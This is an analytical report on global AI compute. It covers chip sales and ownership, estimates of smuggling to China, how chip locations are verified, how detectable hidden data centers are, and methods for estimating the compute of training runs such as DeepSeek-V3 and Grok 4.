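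H100e also measures only peak arithmetic speed. Running an AI agent with a long context depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so Epoch AI has built a separate index for this. By that index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6-fold in H100e, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade press report. The index is also theoretical, and when the analysts tested it on the model Kimi K3, GB300s delivered about half the predicted throughput.

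### The world total and the largest owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100e. Later figures imply roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. All makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then followed the 2.5-fold trend, the next three quarters added about 22 million, bringing the total to a little over 40 million at the end of September 2026. The Nvidia calculation above suggests that this extrapolation could be a few million too high.

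Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, about 25% of the world total, with 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Ben's Bites' *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

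Nvidia does not publish a customer list, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the big cloud companies, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Nvidia's direct customer can also be a server assembler, which sells the finished machine to someone else. A large group of smaller buyers falls under "Other".

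### What customs records add

Sales data show what a company bought but not the country where it installed the chips, which customs records can help determine. Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

Tom's Hardware notes that customs codes alone do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Nvidia's servers fall under code 8471.50, and its accelerators under 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to sort the more detailed American codes and found that AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Mexico and Taiwan accounted for about half of US trade in these goods.

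Chips also cross borders inside other goods. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) reasons that the United States must use about a quarter of the world's chips, yet official figures show it importing only $40 billion worth, or 3% of world imports. Most of the rest presumably arrive inside finished products. Re-exports can cause overcounting, since a GPU that goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then, inside a server, to Texas can appear in two countries' exports. AEI notes that UN data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs territories, so a chip moving from one to the other counts as an export.

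A mismatch between two countries' trade records can be evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to mislead officials in Malaysia but less reason to do so in China, where selling these chips is legal. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but the records don't show which chips the servers contained, and countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

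### Why the owner is often not the user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use, barely appear in it. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google.

Several companies can come between a chip and its user. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. Meta owns one of the world's largest stocks of chips and still rents more from Google and CoreWeave. Outside investors sometimes hold part of a data center through a joint venture. Google's chips serve its research lab DeepMind, its search and advertising systems, and outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. Epoch AI's analysts say they do not know which of these uses is largest at a typical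 cloud giant.

The big cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers. The two sides can share the revenue without the developer leasing particular chips, which makes it unclear whether the cloud company or the developer should count as the chips' user.

Before SpaceX acquired it, SpaceXAI was the only independent developer that owned most of the chips it used. But since May 2026 it has reportedly leased Colossus 1, its original Memphis data center, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) states that SpaceX rents capacity to outside customers including Anthropic and Google, but it doesn't name the sites. A contract or securities filing that gave the site, the number of chips and the start date would show whether the reported lease is correct.

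Neither sales data nor satellite images would show a lease like this, since the owner, the building and the cooling equipment stay the same. But Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e in June, and moving all of that from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have cut SpaceXAI's December 2025 total by 45% and raised Anthropic's by 23%.

### How much each developer uses

The same Epoch AI release estimates the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference together:

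| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published capacity figures covering several years, which it gives in electrical power. Its capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this roughly tenfold growth in power to a 17-fold increase in H100e, and better chips account for the difference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between serving customers and research, including training.

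The interval for Google DeepMind is much wider than the one for SpaceXAI because Google has many other uses for its chips. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google has but not how it divides them among those uses. An outsider could therefore be quite confident that SpaceXAI used less than the other four, but not that OpenAI used more than DeepMind.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest did other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see, or belonged to smaller developers and Chinese companies. Some had probably not been switched on yet. Even the best-supplied developer used less than a tenth of the world's total.

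### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggled chips are listed in official sales records under their first buyer, so they are counted in the world total but under the wrong owner.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. The analysts used two methods to make the estimate.

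The first uses evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations cover about 282,000 H100e. The analysts reduce this figure to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then divide by the share of smuggling that they think is detected. They take 25% as the most likely share, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and halving the assumed rate would double the estimate.

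The other method uses evidence from sellers inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 vendors and the New York Times nearly 100. The analysts assume that between 38 and 150 vendors operated that year, and that a vendor sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They multiply the number of vendors by the sales per vendor, then add an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

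The two models' estimates agree fairly well, but each estimate's interval spans a factor of nine or ten, so they would have agreed over a wide range of true values. The analysts acknowledge that the combined interval is narrower partly because they averaged random draws from the two models. That narrowing would be justified if the models' errors were independent, which is doubtful because some of the same cases appear in both.

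Two other estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS method and vendor numbers in its resale model.

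The case evidence is also concentrated, with two cases making up about 90% of the 282,000 H100e. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest at least half of the total did. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but no court has established that. By contrast, a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global covers only 1,776 H100s.

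Public records alone show very little of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. These findings are firm, with names and dates, but their value is less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case.

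Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until recently. ChinaTalk estimates that these rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, estimates the total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100e. Two methods gave this result: counting the supply of chips and working back from what Chinese models need. ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

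### Checking where chips are

In principle, a chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip is at most 500 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem closer. The check does not reveal who is using the chip.

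The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported AI chips. That December, Nvidia said it had built location software that data center operators could choose to install. The software is of little use against smugglers, because they can choose not to install it. Some checks still rely on site visits. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

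The US rule of November 2026 relies on licences and customer records. Besides the country restrictions described earlier, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

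To stay within the rule, exporters need records of how the data center checks its customers and their ultimate owners. The data center also needs permission if it later starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit. The rule should therefore create many documents linking chips to users, but they will be in company files that outside monitors can't see. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, sees a large loophole because the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. He expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia.

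McGuire wants the US government to be able to see any purchase worldwide of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This would be close to a chip registry, a record of who holds which chips and where. At $43,000 per GPU, $200 million buys about 4,650 chips. A threshold at that level would have covered Megaspeed's imports but missed many of the smaller vendors, and buyers could avoid it by splitting orders. Malaysia is moving toward a national version. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

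### Comparing chips sold with chips found

The mapped data centers had 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November 2026. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio all the mapped data centers together would hold about 17 million H100e. Chips take weeks or months to install after delivery, so the fairest comparison is with the roughly 42 million H100e sold by the end of September. On that basis, the map covers about 40% of the H100e sold, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 46%. Counting sales through the end of November would lower the share to about a third, even though the analysts had found the same data centers.

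About 25 million H100e remain unaccounted for. Some are at sites too small or too old for the map. Holding all 25 million would take around 450 data centers of 50 MW each. Others have been retired but are still included in the sales count. The sales total could also be too high.

Lists of individual systems leave an even larger gap. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 460,904 Hopper GPUs in known clusters, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia says it shipped outside China. Most chips are absent from public lists for ordinary reasons, so a chip's absence is not a sign that someone is hiding it. The gap sets a loose upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, but it is almost forty times the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e, which makes it too large to test the smuggling estimates.

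## Could a large cluster go unnoticed?

Operators of American data centers have to apply for permits, and many also report to investors. For a Chinese site, an outsider usually has only satellite images, a few statements from companies and local governments, and estimates of how many chips domestic makers have sold. That can be enough to estimate the size of a data center whose location is known. Finding an undeclared one is harder, and how hard depends mostly on its size.

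### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what analysts can learn about data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips operating there amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site's estimated IT power is 170 MW.

The power figure starts with cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the North zone has far fewer cooling towers, so the analysts assumed that it holds ordinary servers and left it out. For the four remaining buildings, the cooling model described earlier gives 286 MW. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the analysts then multiply capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area:

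286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

One building, at about 46 MW, has shown no sign of operating, and subtracting it leaves about 170 MW.

The 76% figure seems the least reliable number here, because it is an average for a whole district and Huawei's racks could be fuller or emptier. If the three operating buildings were full, the same calculation would give about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks on the 286 MW figure: a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. If the substation figure is total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 217 MW for computing. That would be closer to the figure after the occupancy adjustment than to the one before it.

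The evidence that the buildings are running is more direct than it was at Abilene, where analysts misjudged two buildings that looked finished. Satellite sensors record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears in the image with colored ghosts around it. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapor was visible. By May, the fans had colored ghosts and cars were parked in front, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational.

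No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling four months earlier. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C equals about 0.76 H100e. If so, Horinger took 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site but doesn't confirm the chip count.

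Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the share to 5.5%. Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power, and most of the remaining gap comes from its Huawei chips, which deliver about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2.

The largest Chinese site may be another campus in Inner Mongolia, for which the evidence is much thinner. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 123,000 H100e on 221 MW there. The analysts estimated that each building opened three months after it looked structurally complete. They name ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the chips' owner and user, but mark both as speculative.

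### Why official totals mislead

China's government and state media publish figures for computing power, often in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) or exaflops (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). These figures are hard to use unless the numerical precision is stated. China Daily, for example, reports that a China Mobile center, also in Horinger, has a capacity of 6,700 petaflops, but it defines a petaflop only as a quadrillion calculations per second. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a clearer figure for the national target, which was 300 exaflops at 32-bit precision in 2025 under the "East Data, West Computing" program.

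The table divides both figures by the H100's peak speed at each of three precisions. The 32-bit speed, about 67 trillion FLOP/s, is for the chip's ordinary arithmetic units.

| Precision assumed | H100s for 6,700 petaflops | H100s for 300 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,400 | 152,000 |
| 16-bit | 6,800 | 303,000 |
| 32-bit | 100,000 | 4.5 million |

Guessing the wrong precision can put an estimate off by a factor of 30. For a single site, imagery can narrow the choice because different power loads need very different cooling equipment. At Huawei's efficiency, 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW, while 6,800 would need about 14 MW. A national total can't be checked this way. It may also include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers, so it would be wrong to read the target as a count of China's AI chips, even at 4.5 million H100s.

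Independent estimates use H100e for this reason. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e of AI computing power, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China. Horinger, Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu site, the three leading candidates from Epoch AI's search of China's data center hubs, together hold about 7% of that.

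### Testing a press claim

On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a data center in the 1 GW class that uses only Chinese chips. Many outlets repeated the claim, including TechNode in *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). The site was already partly operating, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center*, which uses the company's older name. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공* adds that the location and cost are undisclosed. Without a location, outsiders can't examine the building's roof, but they can still compare the claim with the supply of chips.

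Horinger uses about 1.5 kW of IT power per Ascend chip. If 1 GW is the site's total power and its peak PUE is 1.4, about 714 MW is left for computing, enough for 476,000 chips. If 1 GW is IT power, the site could hold 667,000. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 600,000 for Huawei's planned 910C production in 2026. Filling the site would take about 80% to 110% of a year's output of Huawei's main AI chip, which many other Chinese companies also want. Z.ai could also have bought from other makers, but Cambricon, a large Chinese rival to Huawei, was aiming for only 500,000 accelerators that year.

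The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, also limits production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei.

For comparison, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which would be among the largest known clusters of Huawei chips, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies about half an H100e per 950DT, so 160,000 of them would equal roughly 80,000 H100e. A full Z.ai site would have at least four times that capacity.

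The press accounts also differ on how many chips Z.ai has installed. SBS and Xataka report at least 10,000 at the new site, while The Standard reports clusters of more than 10,000 at Z.ai's other facilities. If the new site has 10,000 chips, they would draw about 15 MW, or at most 2% of its capacity.

The claim is probably true if it refers to the building and its planned power supply, but almost certainly false if it means a gigawatt of working chips. Knowing the location would settle much of this. At Horinger's average of about 70 MW per building, Z.ai would need ten to fourteen buildings with dense cooling equipment, which would be hard to miss.

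### What a search can find, by size

So far, operators have wanted people to know about their sites, or at least have not denied that they exist. An international agreement to limit AI development would also have to deal with clusters that a party has not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying such agreements and examine the facility size at which each enforcement method stops working. They conclude that as the relevant clusters shrink, finding hidden facilities is the first method to fail. Supervising known chips and tracking new ones become more expensive but remain possible in principle.

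Overhead imagery works only if a data center looks different from its neighbors, and the main difference is the cooling:

| Size (H100e) | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

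A facility of 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container, and a 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is a reason to look closer. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they can capture only its exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

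Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. An investigator looking for a hidden 10 MW cluster would have to distinguish it from these and from the 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers of that size worldwide. For a 0.1 MW cluster, the candidates include millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The investigator also needs the utility's cooperation, which is unlikely if the government is hiding the cluster.

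Financial and supply records are better at showing who bought chips than where the chips are. A smaller site also has fewer suppliers, permits and employees, so there are fewer documents to find and fewer people who might reveal it.

Deliberate concealment makes detection less likely at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

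Some of the proposed rules would apply to much smaller clusters. Two of the eight proposals would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed) and require licences for clusters starting at 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 100 or 1,000 H100s). Another proposal would monitor anything above 16 H100s. A search from outside has some chance of finding clusters large enough to be prohibited, but very little chance of finding those that exceed only the lower thresholds.

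### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. They acknowledge relying on a single analysis, which used a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

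The sample contained no misses between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The detection rate also excludes false alarms, which are ordinary buildings that the software mistakes for data centers. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce an enormous number of them in a search of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery can be used to find data centers without other leads. A more cautious reading is that images can usually confirm a data center above 10 MW once something else has drawn attention to the site.

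The conversion from 10 MW to 10,000 H100e also holds only for the H100 generation. At Abilene's efficiency, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,400 H100e, and at Horinger's about 4,800. A cluster of Huawei chips therefore draws more power than an Nvidia cluster with the same computing power, which makes it easier to detect. As chips improve, more computing power will fit under 10 MW.

### People

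*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification and treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. Three of the layers rely on technology in or around the chips, much of which nobody has yet built or tested against a determined cheat. The other three, which states could set up soonest, rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

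It is unclear how well whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering would detect a hidden cluster. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. A large cluster needs builders, technicians and engineers over months or years, so such programs have more chances to detect it than to detect a container of servers. An intelligence agency can work without the other side's consent, but third parties may find its conclusions hard to check.

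### How many chips could be missing?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so the size of any single building matters less. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that the chips stay there.

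Chip records also give a rough limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were listed under China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of these chips could be traced too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

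These units are almost certainly H100e rather than chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest owners, given in the previous section, add up to about 14.3 million H100e. Epoch puts their share of the world total at 71%, which implies a total of about 20.2 million H100e. A million H100e is only about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

The figures also date from the end of 2025. The world total was roughly 42 million H100e at the end of September 2026. If the proportions have not changed, about 9.4 million H100e now lack a known major owner, and about 2 million would still lack one after further tracing. Ownership had been getting more concentrated, so both numbers may be somewhat too high.

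An upper limit of 2 million H100e is far too high for the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be bigger than Colossus 2 and need almost 2 GW of power. The missing chips are much more likely to be spread across many owners and places.

But the limit could also be too low, because a traced owner could put chips in an undeclared site. And 2 million is only 5% of the estimated world total, so a 5% error in that total would be as large as the number thought to be missing.

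Production records can fail too, even at the narrowest point of the supply chain. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million chip dies that went to Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. Together, the dies provided about as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

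## How much compute did a training run use, and can a run be seen while it is under way?

Knowing which chips a developer uses does not show how it divides them between training and serving customers. Two standard formulas estimate the compute of a single training run, one from facts about the model and the other from facts about the hardware. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish either set of facts, so outsiders mostly work from indirect evidence, and nearly all their estimates appear after the run is over.

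### Counting operations and counting chips

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's parameters (its weights). During training, the computer also works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. This gives the first formula:

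Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. The parameters in that part are called the active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good test case because its developer disclosed both the model's size and the hardware time. DeepSeek (2024) reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training:

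6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model has 671 billion parameters in total. Using that number by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times too much.

The hardware formula is the one from the first section:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, running 2,048 Nvidia H800s for just under two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. At the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The estimate from the first formula is 35% of that maximum, a normal utilization for a large run.

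This is a fairly loose check. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so utilization is 17% when measured against that peak. If DeepSeek had reported half or twice as many chip-hours, utilization would still have been plausible against one peak or the other. Both sets of numbers also come from the same company. The agreement does rule out a tenfold error, which was worth knowing when many people doubted that the model could have been so cheap.

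*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar test with its own formulas and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU hours. DeepSeek's total was 2.8 million hours, including the stages after pre-training.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that total comes to $5.6 million, which the press often reported as the cost of the model. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis is confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The two figures are compatible because the $5.6 million covers only the rent for the final run, while DeepSeek used the hardware it bought for many things over several years.

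### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek (2026) gives the same model facts for V4, which comes in two sizes. The last column applies the first formula:

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, it still beat V3.2, a later model built on the V3 design, on most benchmarks.

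DeepSeek's account of V4-Pro's training setup gives batch sizes and learning rates but not chip-hours. If the model had trained on H800s at V3's utilization, it would have needed about 7.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. But outsiders can't tell which chips DeepSeek used. The company says it validated one of its communication methods on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which ones trained the model. The token count is also hard to check because the paper names no specific datasets, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out.

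V4-Pro's estimate is only 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The formula ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as texts get longer. The estimate also excludes work that DeepSeek repeated after training became unstable and it had to return the model to an earlier state, and the table covers only pre-training. Any of these omissions could put V4-Pro above the threshold, so an outsider can say only that it used about 10²⁵ FLOP.

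### Estimating closed models

Epoch AI has the largest public database of AI models, covering more than 3,700 models from 1950 onward, according to its *AI scaling*. To find models that might have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, Epoch AI searched the releases of developers known to have enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models that probably exceeded that threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out.

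The evidence behind the estimates varies a lot, and each estimate carries a confidence grade:

| Main evidence | Example | FLOP | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision |
| Parameters and tokens | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision |
| Hardware and duration | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Training cost | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
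| Benchmark scores | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Comparison with related models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the main database now defines its confidence field by the 90% confidence interval of the estimate. This is more useful than a label because readers can use the range in later calculations.

To use a cost, the analyst works out how many chip-hours the money would buy:

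FLOP = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, $20 million buys about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $30 million 1.9 × 10²⁵, and $90 million 5.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI allows for more uncertainty about prices and utilization and gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. A vague remark by an executive can therefore narrow an estimate of training compute to within a factor of ten, and such remarks are often the only evidence available.

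For models with no such remark, the analysts fall back on benchmark scores. They collect scores for models whose compute they know and, for each benchmark, fit a curve relating score to compute. They then read off the compute that would match the closed model's score and take the median across benchmarks. To test the method, they left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

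The method has overestimated the training compute of some models. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly placed it above the threshold. Both models scored higher than the curve predicted for the compute they used. Newer models will also be overestimated because algorithms keep improving, which is why Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores depend partly on compute used after training. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so benchmark scores have become a poor guide to training compute just as developers disclose less.

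### Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI (now SpaceXAI) released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 required 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Two methods give the same cost, one based on rental prices and the other on the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both use the same estimate of chip-hours, so an error in that estimate would affect both results.

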